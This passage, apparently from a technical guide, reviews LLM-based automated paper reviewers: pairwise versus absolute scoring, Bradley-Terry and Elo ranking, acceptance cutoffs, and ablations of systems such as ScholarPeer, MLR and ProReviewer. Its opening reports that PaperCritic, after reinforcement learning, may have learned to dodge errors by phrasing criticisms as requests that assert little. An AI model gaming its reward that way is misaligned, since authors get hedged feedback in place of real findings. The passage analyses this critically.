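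PaperCritic may also have learned to avoid mistakes by phrasing its criticisms as requests. The phrase "can you" appeared in none of its criticisms after supervised fine-tuning and in 71.9% after reinforcement learning. The share of sound criticisms was 15.5 percentage points higher among those with the phrase. A request such as "can you provide evidence that the two budgets were equal?" asserts little, so it is unlikely to rest on a false premise. Asking is good practice when a reviewer is unsure, but an author would learn more from a reviewer who had found both budgets. PaperCritic was less reliable when it claimed a specific error in a paper's notation. In one case it proposed a correction identical to the original expression.

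This could explain why Opus 5's eight criticisms per paper covered about 4.5 of the 6.1 reference criticisms, even though only about 2.3 of the eight were good by GPT-5.4's standards. One criticism can cover several references, but Opus 5 also seems to have raised many of the right objections but included a wrong premise. Ryu and colleagues similarly attribute the frontier models' low precision to unsupported claims.

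Seven human experts each compared PaperCritic's and DeepSeek's reviews of one paper, and five preferred PaperCritic's. This sample is too small to settle whether PaperCritic's reviews are more useful, because at least five of the seven would prefer them by chance about 23% of the time if the two were equally good. Each expert also picked the five best criticisms from the two reviews, and 19 of the 35 came from PaperCritic.

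PaperCritic also covers only part of a reviewer's job. Ryu and colleagues excluded novelty, clarity, overall recommendations and any criticism that cites other papers. A conference would need another tool, or a person, to cover these.

### When training is worth the trouble

Training makes most sense for a builder who has to use a small model, for instance when confidential papers can't leave the organisation's own computers. Training quadrupled the F1 of PaperCritic's 4B model, which prompting alone is unlikely to achieve. The builder also needs a reliable way to judge individual criticisms, since a poor soundness check reduced PaperCritic's score by more than half.

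Saving money is a weaker reason to train a reviewer model. The AAAI reviewer cost less than $1 per paper with a frontier model of its time, while training requires labelled data, GPUs and people who can run it. A trained reviewer also has to be retrained whenever a better base model appears, whereas a builder with a good prompt can switch models in an afternoon and test the result.

Calibrating a prompted model is an easier way to correct inflated scores than training a reviewer model. A builder can run the prompted model on a few hundred papers with known human scores and fit a formula that converts its ratings to the human scale. This would correct the overall level of the scores but wouldn't improve the ranking of papers. OpenReviewer's test mostly demonstrated an improvement of this kind. Models trained on pairs of papers are a more natural choice for ranking.

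A builder who can use a frontier model should first try checking its reviews against PaperCritic's definitions. The frontier models in the test wrote their reviews in one pass, with no check afterwards. A second pass could test each criticism's premise against the paper and correct the wrong ones. Deleting every unsound criticism would be riskier, because many of Opus 5's unsound criticisms apparently contained a real objection. If the corrected reviews match PaperCritic's precision and keep most of Opus 5's recall, the builder doesn't need to train a model.

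## Scoring papers one at a time or comparing them

Even a well-calibrated reviewer usually scores each paper without seeing the competing papers. It has to decide whether a paper deserves a 6 or a 7, and many models give nearly every paper one of those two scores. Some developers therefore ask the model which of two papers is better, and use many such answers to rank the papers.

### Ratings, pairs and tournaments

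In absolute scoring, the model scores one paper per call on a fixed scale. In group scoring, it scores several papers in one call. It can then compare the papers with each other, but a 7 in a strong group may mean something different from a 7 in a weak one.

In pairwise comparison, the model reads two papers and picks the better one. A statistical model then combines the answers. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each paper i a strength β(i) and assumes that

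P(i beats j) = exp(β(i)) / (exp(β(i)) + exp(β(j))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β(i) − β(j))))

Two papers of equal strength each win half the time. A paper that is stronger by 1 wins 73% of the time, and one that is stronger by 2 wins 88%. A program searches for the strengths that make the observed results most probable, then sorts the papers by strength. The estimates account for the strength of each opponent, so five wins over strong papers count for more than five over weak ones.

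Elo ratings, which come from chess, use the same curve on a different scale but change after every comparison. If papers A and B have ratings R(A) and R(B), then A's expected score is

E(A) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A)) / 400))

and its new rating is

R(A) + K × (S(A) − E(A))

where S(A) is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and K sets the size of the steps. Suppose A has a rating of 1500, B has 1600, and K is 32. A's expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^0.25), or 0.36. If A wins, it gains 32 × 0.64, or about 20 points, and B loses the same number. If B wins, only about 12 points change hands, because that result was more likely. Elo ratings depend on the order of the comparisons, whereas a Bradley-Terry fit uses all the results at once.

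A Swiss tournament pairs papers at random in the first round, then pairs papers with similar records in later rounds while avoiding rematches. The number of rounds is usually the base-2 logarithm of the number of papers, rounded up, so 1,000 papers need 10 rounds and 5,000 comparisons. The final scores are coarse because a paper's record after 10 rounds can take only 21 values, from 0 to 10 in steps of a half.

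Comparing every pair of papers soon takes too many model calls. n papers form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for 10 papers, 499,500 for 1,000 and about 200 million for 20,000. Showing each pair in both orders, to cancel any preference for the paper shown first, doubles the number of calls. Builders therefore compare only a sample of the pairs. Two papers that are never compared directly can still be ranked through their comparisons with other papers, as long as the sampled pairs link all the papers together.

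A fairly small sample of the possible pairs can be enough to rank papers. *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* (Epstein, Dwaraknath and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5-mini to compare 1,000 ICLR 2025 submissions, pairing each paper with a random opponent in each round. After 5 rounds, the Bradley-Terry ranking put a random accepted paper above a random rejected one 65% of the time. This rose to 69% after 10 rounds, and another 30 rounds (15,000 comparisons) raised it only to 71%.

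### Citations, topics and institutions

*From Replication to Redesign* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case for comparison. They had GPT-4o-mini make 3 million comparisons among the 7,158 submissions to ICLR 2024, at a cost of about $1,350. They gave the model each paper's title, abstract, captions and main text. They then ranked the papers with a Bradley-Terry model, "accepted" as many from the top as the conference had accepted, and counted citations.

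| Method of selection | Average citations per accepted paper |
|---|---|
| Pairwise ranking | 20.00 |
| Human decisions | 19.36 |
| Pairwise ranking, with the same mix of research areas as the human decisions | 18.97 |
| Ratings by GPT-4o-mini | 11.41 |
| Random choice | 8.56 |

The pairwise ranking did as well as the conference, even though acceptance makes a paper more visible, which favours the human choices. It also did far better than the ratings, most of which were 6 or 7. But the ratings took only about 29,000 calls, for three reviews and a meta-review per paper, which is roughly a hundredth of the number used for comparisons. With only 1,000 comparisons, the pairwise ranking was about as good as random choice. So the experiment shows that comparison works at a large scale, but not that it works better than rating for the same number of calls.

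The ranking also agreed with ICLR's decisions less than the two NeurIPS committees in 2021 agreed with each other, after accounting for chance. Cohen's kappa, calculated from the table Zhang and colleagues published, is about 0.14 for the ranking and ICLR and about 0.34 for the two committees. The ranking accepted 41.0% of the papers that ICLR had accepted, which Zhang and colleagues consider roughly on par with the 48% overlap between the committees. But ICLR accepted a larger share of its papers than NeurIPS did, so more overlap would occur by chance.

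The ranking favored some fields and institutions more than people did. It accepted 56% of the robotics papers, while people accepted 32%, but only 12% of the papers on learning theory, while people accepted 50%. Its top papers also had abstracts more similar to others at the same conference, which suggests less novel topics. Ten institutions produced 37.2% of its top ICLR 2024 papers, compared with 26.7% of the human reviewers' top papers. The prompt had no field for authors or affiliations, so this preference may have come through topic, writing style or the scale of the experiments. Zhang and colleagues compared these patterns with human decisions and not with the ratings, so the cause could be GPT-4o-mini rather than the pairwise method.

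*TastyBench* (2025), an early research update, had less success. It ranked papers from pairwise comparisons of their summaries and found that models near the frontier were "quite bad" at predicting how fast papers gain citations. The summaries may have left out useful details, but the result is a reason not to assume that comparing papers predicts their impact in general.

### A model trained to compare

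The models in those experiments were not specially trained to compare papers. Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Isolated Scoring to Collaborative Ranking*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to do so from titles and abstracts. Each training pair was two ICLR papers whose average human scores differed by at least 1.5 points. The model learned first from written examples of reasoning, then from reinforcement learning that rewarded it for picking the paper with the higher score.

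To rank new papers, they sampled 5% of the possible pairs, choosing some pairs because the papers were on similar subjects and others at random, and fitted a Bradley-Terry model. The table shows results on ICLR 2025 papers.

| Reviewer | Method | Rank correlation with human scores | Kappa with decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained comparison model, 7B | Pairs | 0.409 | 0.346 |
| DeepReviewer, 14B | Absolute scores | 0.401 | 0.251 |
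| Prompted OpenAI model | Pairs | 0.264 | 0.170 |
| Prompted OpenAI model (The AI Scientist's reviewer) | Absolute scores | 0.311 | 0.125 |
| The same 7B model before training | Pairs | 0.084 | 0.053 |

Training the model mattered much more than switching from single scores to paired comparisons. Before training, the model tended to favour whichever paper came first, and its ranking was nearly useless. With prompted models from Google, comparing papers gave a higher rank correlation than scoring them one at a time (0.235 against 0.166). With prompted models from Zhipu, both methods gave about 0.30.

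Overall, the trained model ordered the papers only slightly better than DeepReviewer did, but it was better at telling accepted papers from rejected ones. It ranked a random accepted paper above a random rejected one 74% of the time, compared with 66% for DeepReviewer. Its decisions may also have benefited from a sensible cutoff, because Zheng and colleagues had it accept 31.4% of papers, the average rate at the two previous ICLR conferences.

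### Five methods on the same papers

Huang and Zhou tested absolute and comparative methods side by side in October 2026. They tried direct rating (their name for the ratings of abstracts described earlier), group scoring with five papers at a time, Elo, a Swiss tournament, and "anchor" rating, in which the model also sees three similar papers with their human scores. They started with 232 ICLR 2025 submissions, chosen to cover scores from 1 to 10. The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini, which read only titles and abstracts.

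| Method | Model calls | Rank correlation with human scores | Average score minus human average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | 232 | 0.422 | +2.13 |
| Elo | 1,160 | 0.410 | +0.67 |
| Group scoring (average of three runs) | About 46 per run | 0.388 | +1.98 |
| Anchor rating | 232 | 0.369 | +2.51 |
| Swiss tournament | 928 | 0.080 | +0.04 |

Direct rating and Elo ordered the papers about equally well. Group scoring had an advantage in this table because it averaged three runs, and its single runs reached only 0.28 to 0.34. Group scoring also gave higher scores to papers that came earlier in the prompt. Anchor rating didn't help, probably because the example papers mostly had middling scores and covered little of the scale.

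The results were very different when Huang and Zhou turned scores into decisions, counting a paper as accepted at 6 or above and applying the same cutoff to human and model scores. Direct rating rejected only 4.3% of the papers with an average human score below 6, while Elo rejected 66.4%. Direct rating made the right decision on 42.2% of all papers and Elo on 64.2%, compared with 60.3% for rejecting every paper.

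Direct rating overrated one submission, which described a way to visualise the development of a scientific field. All three human reviewers gave it a 1, but GPT-4o-mini called its methodology "sound" and rated it 7. The model rated it 7 again when shown three related papers whose human scores averaged 3.7. In three runs of group scoring with randomly chosen groups, the paper received 5, 4 and 5.

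The best method also depended on the model. For gpt-oss-120b, it was group scoring, with a rank correlation of 0.338, compared with 0.035 for Elo. For Llama 3.3 70B, it was the Swiss tournament, with 0.140, while direct rating had no correlation with human scores. These open models used shorter prompts for every method except direct rating, so the comparison between models isn't exact, but a method that suits one model may not suit another.

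### Ordering papers and placing the cutoff

Rank correlation measures only the order of the papers. If a model scores four papers 6.5, 7, 7.5 and 8, and human reviewers score them 3, 5, 7 and 8, the model's order is perfect. But a cutoff of 6 accepts all four, including the two weak ones. Raising the cutoff to 7.25 rejects only those two, without changing any of the model's scores.

GPT-4o-mini's direct ratings had this problem, because 97% fell between 6 and 8. Elo ratings aren't on a 1 to 10 scale, so Huang and Zhou rescaled them, with the lowest at 1 and the highest at 10. This put many papers below 6, whether or not the comparisons were better than the direct ratings.

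To separate the two effects, they set each method's cutoff so that it rejected as nearly as possible the same share of papers as the human scores did. They did this on a much larger set. All 11,513 scored submissions to ICLR 2025 received ratings, and the decision figures cover the 8,655 that hadn't been withdrawn.

| Method | Rank correlation | Weak papers rejected, cutoff at 6 | Kappa, cutoff at 6 | Kappa, own cutoff | Right decisions, own cutoff |
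|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct rating (average of three) | 0.204 | 0.5% | 0.004 | 0.112 | 57.7% |
| Elo (25 comparisons per paper) | 0.142 | 61.4% | 0.076 | 0.079 | 55.6% |
| Swiss tournament (14 rounds) | 0.113 | 80.6% | 0.061 | 0.078 | 55.6% |
| Reject everything | none | 100% | 0 | 0 | 59.5% |

With the cutoff raised from 6 to 7.67, direct rating rejected 66.9% of weak papers, up from 0.5%. Its kappa was then 0.032 higher than Elo's (95% confidence interval 0.006 to 0.058), and it used about a quarter as many calls. But changing the cutoff can't correct a poor ranking, and the new cutoff also rejected about 56% of the papers that human reviewers had scored 6 or higher (calculated from the published figures).

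With the human scores as the standard, no method made more correct decisions than rejecting every paper would. When Huang and Zhou used ICLR's actual decisions instead, direct rating with its own cutoff did slightly better than rejecting everything, at 57.5% against 57.2%. This advantage is much too small to justify using direct rating to accept or reject papers.

All the methods did worse on the full set because its papers were harder to tell apart. Most submissions in the full set had average scores between 5 and 7, while the set of 232 papers had roughly equal numbers at most scores. With the cutoff at 6, Elo's kappa fell from 0.267 to 0.076, although human reviewers scored about the same share of papers below 6 in both sets. A builder should therefore choose and test a cutoff on papers with the same mix of quality as those the system will review.

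How much the cutoff matters depends on the use. A conference with a fixed number of places can accept papers from the top of the ranking without setting a cutoff in advance, but a tool that tells one author whether a paper is ready has no ranking to use, so its scoring scale has to be accurate. Huang and Zhou knew the true share of weak papers, but a real conference would have to estimate it from earlier years, as Zheng and colleagues did.

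Both direct rating and the Swiss tournament also left many papers tied. In the smaller test, direct rating used only five different scores, and 87 of the 232 papers shared the highest, so no cutoff could pick the best 20 of those papers. In the Swiss tournament on the full set, 2,404 papers shared one score. Averaging several ratings breaks some ties. A builder could also compare only the papers that remain tied near the cutoff, although Huang and Zhou didn't test that design.

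### Spending the same budget on ratings

Elo used five times as many calls as direct rating on the 232 papers, because each paper took part in 10 comparisons and each comparison covered two papers. Huang and Zhou therefore also ran direct rating five times per paper and averaged the results.

| Method | Calls per paper | Rank correlation | Kappa, cutoff at 6 | Kappa, own cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
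| Direct rating | 1 | 0.396 | 0.046 | 0.288 |
| Direct rating | 5 | 0.482 | 0.046 | 0.296 |
| Elo | 5 | 0.410 | 0.267 | 0.225 |

At equal cost, averaged ratings ordered the papers better than Elo did. Averaging didn't improve decisions at the fixed cutoff, because it didn't remove the constant bias.

Extra comparisons helped less. On the full set, going from 15 to 25 comparisons per paper raised Elo's rank correlation only from 0.132 to 0.142. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.811, even though the 25 comparisons included the original 15, so the random choice of opponents still affected many papers' positions.

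These results are a strong reason to try averaged ratings first, but they may not hold for current reviewers. All three models are old, and only GPT-4o-mini rated the full set. The models judged abstracts or summaries of 200 to 300 words, never whole papers. Abstracts worked better than summaries, but full text might work better still. In a small test on 100 papers, Epstein and colleagues found that comparisons of full papers agreed better with human judgements than comparisons of abstracts did.

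Using Elo may also have made comparison look worse than it is. Huang and Zhou updated the ratings one result at a time, and they acknowledge that fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the same results would have been stronger. That fit needs no further model calls, so a builder who has already collected comparisons has little reason to use Elo.

### Human reviewers and citations as yardsticks

Human reviewers did much better on the same task. Huang and Zhou compared single reviewers' scores with the average of the other reviewers' scores for the same ICLR 2025 papers. The rank correlation was 0.445 and kappa was 0.341, compared with 0.204 and 0.112 for the best automated method on the full set. The 232 papers on which direct rating achieved 0.422 are an easier set, so that result is not directly comparable with the human figure.

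The ranking of the methods changed when Huang and Zhou measured success by citations instead. They had usable citation counts for 126 of the 232 papers. Human scores had the highest rank correlation with citations, 0.568, followed by group scoring (0.380), Elo (0.308) and direct rating (0.238). Elo's lead over direct rating is in the same direction as Zhang and colleagues' result, but far smaller.

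Group scoring was the only automated method whose correlation with citations persisted among accepted papers alone, at 0.330. Most of its correlation also remained after Huang and Zhou controlled for the human scores, so it may contain information about later impact that reviewers' scores don't. The result comes from 126 papers from one conference, so it is worth testing again but isn't yet a reason to choose group scoring.

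### Sending extra reviews to borderline papers

A rough ranking can still be useful if a mistake does little harm. Epstein and colleagues propose using one to decide which papers get an additional human reviewer. Conferences often have reviewers to spare after giving every paper the minimum number of reviews, and an extra opinion is most likely to change the decision on a borderline paper. The ranking would be ready before human reviewing starts, and the people deciding which papers to accept would never see it.

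They tested the idea on the 1,000 papers that GPT-5-mini had compared after reading up to ten pages of each. The ranking cost about $120. In both the model's ranking and a human ranking based on decisions and scores, they marked the 30% of papers nearest the acceptance line as borderline. Of the model's borderline papers, 41% were also borderline in the human ranking, compared with 30% for a random choice.

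For a conference with N papers and enough spare reviewers to give a share s of them one more review, they estimate the benefit as

improved decisions = (overlap × s − s²) × N × Δ

Here Δ is how much more often one review changes the decision on a borderline paper than on another paper. The estimate of 2.4 percentage points comes from removing one review at a time from papers that had at least four. With 30,000 papers and s = 0.3, the conference has 9,000 extra reviews. The ranking assigns 3,690 of them to borderline papers, while random assignment would give those papers 2,700. The additional 990 reviews improve about 24 decisions (990 × 0.024).

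That gain is small, and the 95% confidence interval for Δ alone, 0.3 to 4.5 points, puts it anywhere from about 3 to 45 decisions. The estimate also counts every changed decision as an improvement, although an extra reviewer can be wrong. But the cost is low, about $1,800 for the full conference at a discounted price, or about $75 per improved decision. A paper that the ranking misplaces still gets the minimum number of reviews, so errors do much less damage than they would in an accept-or-reject decision.

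### Comparing research proposals

A research proposal is harder to judge than a finished paper because it has no results to check. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

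Before the discussions, the researchers agreed with colleagues on only 53% of pairs of proposals written for the same question. Anthropic, where two of the benchmark's three developers work, explains that the team looked for cases where people agree, because without agreement the right answer is unclear. The final benchmark has 92 pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. The scores of other researchers, who hadn't discussed the proposals with that person, implied the same preference an estimated 77% of the time.

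When comparing proposals directly, the best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred one 60% of the time, and the other models were within the range expected from guessing. Direct comparison hardly helped Fable 5, since its scores implied the right preference 58% of the time when it scored each proposal separately.

Baig and colleagues found two biases that could also affect comparisons of papers. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, even though they were instructed not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question.

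A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had enough time or resources to form a considered opinion. By the commenter's estimate, the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 wrote little reasoning and couldn't search the web. More reasoning did help Fable 5, which scored only 48% at its lowest effort setting.

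## Testing which components improve the reviews

Whether to rate papers singly or in pairs is one of the choices in designing an automated reviewer. An ablation can separate the effect of this choice from the effects of the others, but the result depends on what the ablation changes and what it holds constant.

### Removing parts, adding parts and changing the model

The usual ablation is to remove one part from a finished system and run the system again, as DIAGPaper and PaperCritic did. A builder can also start from the baseline and add one part, which is how The AI Scientist tested reflection and extra reviews with o4-mini. A third method is to run each design with each of several backbone models.

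These methods can give conflicting results. Suppose a builder measures recall of planted errors for a system with a search agent and a questioning agent that turns search results into criticisms. The numbers are invented.

| Version | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 40% | 60% |
| With search | 41% | 61% |
| With questions | 50% | 62% |
| With both | 60% | 63% |

With the older model, adding search to the single prompt raises the score by only one point, because nothing uses the results. Removing search from the full system lowers the score by ten points, because the questioning agent relies on those results. Conversely, if two checking agents find the same errors, each looks valuable when added alone and useless when only that one is removed. With the newer model, the whole design gains only three points, so an ablation on the older model would be a poor reason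 to build it today.

Scoring a stage by its own findings, as the SPECS test of AAAI's reviewer did, doesn't replace an ablation, because the rest of the system might have caught many of the same errors without that stage.

Removing an agent also removes its model calls and sometimes its tools, so a fair test replaces it with a general-purpose agent that rereads the paper using the same number of tokens and the same tools.

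### The agents in ScholarPeer

*ScholarPeer*, which researchers at Google first posted in January 2026 and later revised, is a good case to work through because it reports a separate removal for each of five parts. The revised system runs on Gemini 3.1 Pro and works as follows:

1. **Summary.** An agent condenses the paper to its main claims, method and evidence.
2. **Literature.** An agent searches the web for work in the paper's subfield, then does three more rounds of searching to fill gaps and find recent preprints.
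3. **History.** A "historian" agent arranges the results into a chronological account of the field.
4. **Missing baselines.** A "baseline scout" searches for methods and datasets that the authors should have compared against but didn't.
5. **Questions and answers.** The system writes ten probing questions about novelty and soundness. It answers each from the summary, checks the answer against the account of the field and records any discrepancy.
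6. **Review.** A final agent writes the review from the summary and the checked answers, following the venue's guidelines.

Answering from the summary could hide a flaw like the one in the invented paper on image classifiers. If the summary leaves out the appendix table with the 90 and 30 training passes, the answer to a question about whether the training budgets were equal will just repeat the authors' claim. *ScholarPeer* acknowledges that the rival reviewer from AI-Scientist-v2 is sometimes better at catching internal inconsistencies.

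Each review takes about 20 model calls, 429,000 input tokens and 26,000 output tokens. That costs about $1.20 and takes about ten minutes.

For the ablation, an LLM judge compared each version's reviews of 200 ICLR papers with reviews by AI-Scientist-v2, which also ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The last column is a rough calculation from the published win rates.

| Version | Win rate | Drop in points | 95% interval for the drop |
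|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 85% | | |
| Without the historian | 81% | 4 | -3 to 11 |
| Without the literature agent | 79% | 6 | -2 to 14 |
| Without the baseline scout | 76% | 9 | 1 to 17 |
| Without the summary | 75% | 10 | 2 to 18 |
| Without questions and answers | 59% | 26 | 18 to 34 |

### Which drops could be noise

With n papers and win rates p and q, the standard error of the difference is roughly

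√(p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/n)

For the historian, the standard error of the difference is √(0.85 × 0.15/200 + 0.81 × 0.19/200), or 3.8 points. A difference usually has to be about twice its standard error before chance is an unlikely explanation, so the four-point drop, which is eight papers out of 200, could easily be noise. The 26-point drop is six times its standard error of 4.3 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation for it.

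The full system's results show how much a sample of 200 papers can vary. Its win rate against the same rival was 81.3% on the whole set of about 1,800 papers, 3.7 points lower than on the sample. That gap is nearly as large as the drop from removing the historian.

The formula assumes that the two versions reviewed different papers. They reviewed the same ones, so a paired analysis would probably be more precise, but it requires knowing on which papers the winner changed. If removing the historian turned eight wins into losses and changed nothing else, the effect would be hard to attribute to chance. If it turned 24 wins into losses and 16 losses into wins, the net loss would still be eight wins, but chance could explain it.

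The baseline scout and the summary probably help, but the evidence is borderline. The intervals for both drops exclude zero, but testing five removals gives five chances for a component to look important by luck.

Even the 26-point drop has more than one possible explanation. Writing and answering the questions takes about 12 of the 20 calls, so the version without this step made far fewer calls. The final agent normally receives the other agents' findings about the field only through the checked answers, so removing the step may also have cut off those findings. The result is strong evidence that the step matters, but it doesn't show that questioning works better than using those 12 calls for something else.

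These win rates measure an LLM judge's preferences, not how many flaws the reviews found. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, could search the web to verify cited papers. This may have led it to favour reviews that discuss outside work, and three of the agents are designed to provide that discussion. In a separate check of 100 papers, the judge agreed with human experts 88% of the time.

Human experts also compared ScholarPeer with five other systems, on 20 papers each, without knowing which system wrote which review. They consistently preferred ScholarPeer. Twenty papers give only a rough estimate of the win rate, since 15 wins, for example, would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 51% to 91%. The experts compared only complete systems, so the evidence for the individual agents comes only from the LLM judge.

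### Search and the choice of backbone model

The baselines ScholarPeer was first compared with couldn't search, so its lead might have come from the search tool. The revised version of the paper therefore gives the baselines search too. An LLM judge scored reviews from 1 to 10, where 5 means as good as the strongest points in the paper's human reviews. Adding search raised a single agent's score from 4.50 to 4.65 with Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 4.52 to 4.75 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while ScholarPeer scored 6.12.

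*ScholarPeer* concludes that its structured reasoning matters more than internet access. The baselines gained little from search, which supports the part about internet access. But even with search they did less work than ScholarPeer, so some of the remaining gap may come from that extra work rather than from the structured reasoning. ScholarPeer won 54% of comparisons with its closest rival, Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which also searches the literature. On 50 papers, that is too close to even to show which system is better.

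The baselines also show how much a design's value can depend on the backbone model. The next table comes from the January version, in which ScholarPeer always ran on Gemini 3 Pro. A lower win rate for ScholarPeer means a stronger baseline.

| Opponent | ScholarPeer's win rate when the opponent used Gemini 3 Pro | When the opponent used Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 73.0% | 75.1% |
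| AgentReview | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | 81.6% | 65.8% |

The single agent was harder to beat than either of the older multi-agent systems with Gemini, but easier to beat than both with Claude. A builder who tested only one model would therefore conclude either that these two multi-agent designs make reviews worse (with Gemini) or that they help (with Claude). The quality scores in the revised version follow the same pattern with Gemini 3.1 Pro, though the differences are small.

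Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also the judge, so it may have favoured its own reviews. This bias can't fully explain the reversal, because the single Claude agent should have benefited from it too.

The revised version also swapped the two models, so that Claude wrote all the reviews and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged them. ScholarPeer then won 79.6% of comparisons with AI-Scientist-v2 and 78.8% with AgentReview. This is good evidence that ScholarPeer's lead over those systems doesn't depend on one model or one judge. Nobody repeated the individual agent removals with Claude, so each agent's effect might differ with that model.

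### How much *Beyond Imitation* credits to model and design

*Beyond Imitation* (October 2026) uses models from 2025 and planted contradictions to try to separate the two influences. Its full benchmark has 1,164 contradictions in versions of 257 conference papers. Gemini 2.5 Pro first maps each paper as a network of claims, evidence and methods. GPT-4.1 then rewrites passages at different distances from a main claim, measured in links in the network. An error at distance 0 contradicts a main claim directly, while one several links away might change only an implementation detail.

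The reviewer it proposes, Multi-Layered Review (MLR), is designed to understand a paper before judging it. The model outlines the paper in the first pass, reads it closely and takes notes on the evidence, assumptions and gaps in the second, and writes the review in the third. The complete system can also summarise the appendix and search the literature, but the contradiction test did not include those parts.

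The comparison reviewer, LLM-Review, uses the simpler method from Liang and colleagues' 2023 study. OpenAI's o3 judged whether each review had identified the contradiction.

| Reviewer | All contradictions found | Contradictions of a main claim found |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-Review with a GPT model, paper cut short | 6.4% | 14.6% |
| LLM-Review with Claude Sonnet 4, paper not cut short | 16.4% | 35.4% |
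| MLR with Claude Sonnet 4, all three passes in one prompt | 24.8% | 56.7% |
| MLR with Claude Sonnet 4, three passes | 28.3% | 60.8% |
| MLR with Claude Sonnet 4, four reviews | 41.0% | 73.4% |

*Beyond Imitation* attributes the improvement to both the model and the design, since changing the model gained 10 points and changing the design gained another 12. But the original LLM-Review was limited to about 6,500 tokens per paper, and the version with the new model was given the full text, which may account for some of the 10 points. The table also doesn't include MLR with the GPT model, which would show whether the design helps a different backbone.

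A single prompt with all three sets of instructions kept most of the design's gain and cost about two-thirds less. It ran on only 497 of the altered papers, so the 3.5-point gap from the three-pass version is approximate. Still, the instructions to understand the paper first seem to matter more than the separate calls. A builder could try them in the baseline prompt before adding agents.

Writing four reviews instead of one increased the number of contradictions found by about as much as the design did, at four times the cost. A contradiction counted as found if any of the four reviews identified it, and the test did not penalize false alarms. In a separate user study of the complete system, authors agreed with 56 of the 82 weaknesses they rated (68%).

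MLR's lead was smaller on real errors than on the planted contradictions, where a single MLR review had found more than four times as many as AgentReview. *Beyond Imitation* tested MLR on 211 withdrawn papers by checking whether a review raised a problem similar to the one in the authors' retraction comment. MLR did so for 26.1% of the papers and AgentReview, the next-best system, for 18.5%. The two systems used different backbone models in both tests, so neither result measures the effect of the design alone.

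### ProReviewer's ablations

Fang and colleagues (June 2026) ran a better-controlled comparison with ProReviewer, the agent that reads one section at a time and keeps structured notes. They trained a version of ReviewRL on the same papers, with the same 8B backbone, training stages and rewards. ProReviewer scored 0.57 on average, against 0.49 for ReviewRL, and found 27% of planted errors, against 17%. The difference therefore probably comes largely from how the two systems read a paper, although their token use also differed.

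They also removed parts of ProReviewer. Its score is the average of five measures. Four are LLM judges' ratings of the review, and the fifth is how close the review's overall rating is to the human average. The "valid" columns concern outputs that followed the required format.

| Version | Score, all outputs | Valid outputs | Score, valid outputs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.57 | 98.7% | 0.58 |
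| Without structured notes | 0.35 | 98.8% | 0.35 |
| Without step-by-step reading decisions | 0.44 | 99.5% | 0.45 |
| Without reinforcement learning | 0.19 | 29.2% | 0.43 |
| Without any training | 0.13 | 27.8% | 0.32 |

In the version without step-by-step decisions, the model still kept notes but produced everything in one pass. Removing the notes lowered performance more. Both versions nearly always produced a valid review, so formatting failures don't explain either drop.

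Failed runs explain much of the apparent effect of training. Removing reinforcement learning lowered the overall score by 0.38, but by only 0.15 among valid outputs. Without it, the small model often failed to finish a usable review. A larger model that already follows the format might gain much less, so a builder should report failed runs separately from the quality of successful ones.

The design also helped a larger model that had no special training. With Qwen3.5-397B as the backbone for every system, ProReviewer averaged 0.60, ahead of TreeReview's 0.55. However, its ratings were further from the human average than the other systems' ratings, so its higher overall score doesn't mean it rates papers better.

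Fang and colleagues then tested whether ProReviewer led because it used more tokens. To match its token use, they gave AgentReview six attempts at each paper and kept the best result. This raised AgentReview's score from 0.44 to 0.50 and cut ProReviewer's lead by nearly half, from 0.13 to 0.07. Keeping the best result favoured AgentReview, and so did its 397B model, since ProReviewer made only one attempt with its trained 8B model.

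Five experienced reviewers also compared ProReviewer with the other systems on 50 papers, without knowing which system wrote which review. They preferred ProReviewer to all the others on three of four qualities. TreeReview was slightly ahead on the fourth, how well a review justifies its criticisms. As with ScholarPeer, the human comparison covered only complete systems, not versions with parts removed.

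### Why PRISM can't identify the useful part

PRISM (May 2026) compares complete systems, so a builder can use it to choose among existing reviewers but not to decide which part to copy. In the version with 1,000 papers, Phan and colleagues found that Reviewer2 had the highest recall of critical flaws, 0.591, compared with 0.343 for human reviewers and 0.272 for TreeReview. Reviewer2 writes questions about a paper and then answers them in a review, but the comparison doesn't show whether the questions improve its recall.

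But TreeReview also works by asking questions, and the systems differ in other ways:

| System | Backbone model in the test | Context limit in tokens | Output limit in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer2 | Qwen-3.5-14B | 80,000 | 7,000 |
| TreeReview | Qwen3-14B | 80,000 | 7,000 |
| DeepReview | Its own 14B model, with literature search | Not stated for the main model | 7,000 |
| CycleReviewer | Its own 8B model | 24,000 | 3,000 |

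Phan and colleagues replaced Reviewer2's original models because those models wrote poor reviews. They say the two prompted systems use the same backbone model, but they give a different model name for each. If both names are right, Reviewer2's newer model could explain some of its lead. CycleReviewer had less room to list flaws than the other systems, which could lower its recall regardless of its design.

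The main results also depend on one small LLM judge, and a second judge checked only a subset. Testing whether Reviewer2's questions help would require running its backbone model with and without them at the same token limit.

### A minimal test plan

A builder who wants to know whether a new part is worth its cost can start with four versions that all have the same files, tools and total token budget:

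| Version | How it spends the budget |
|---|---|
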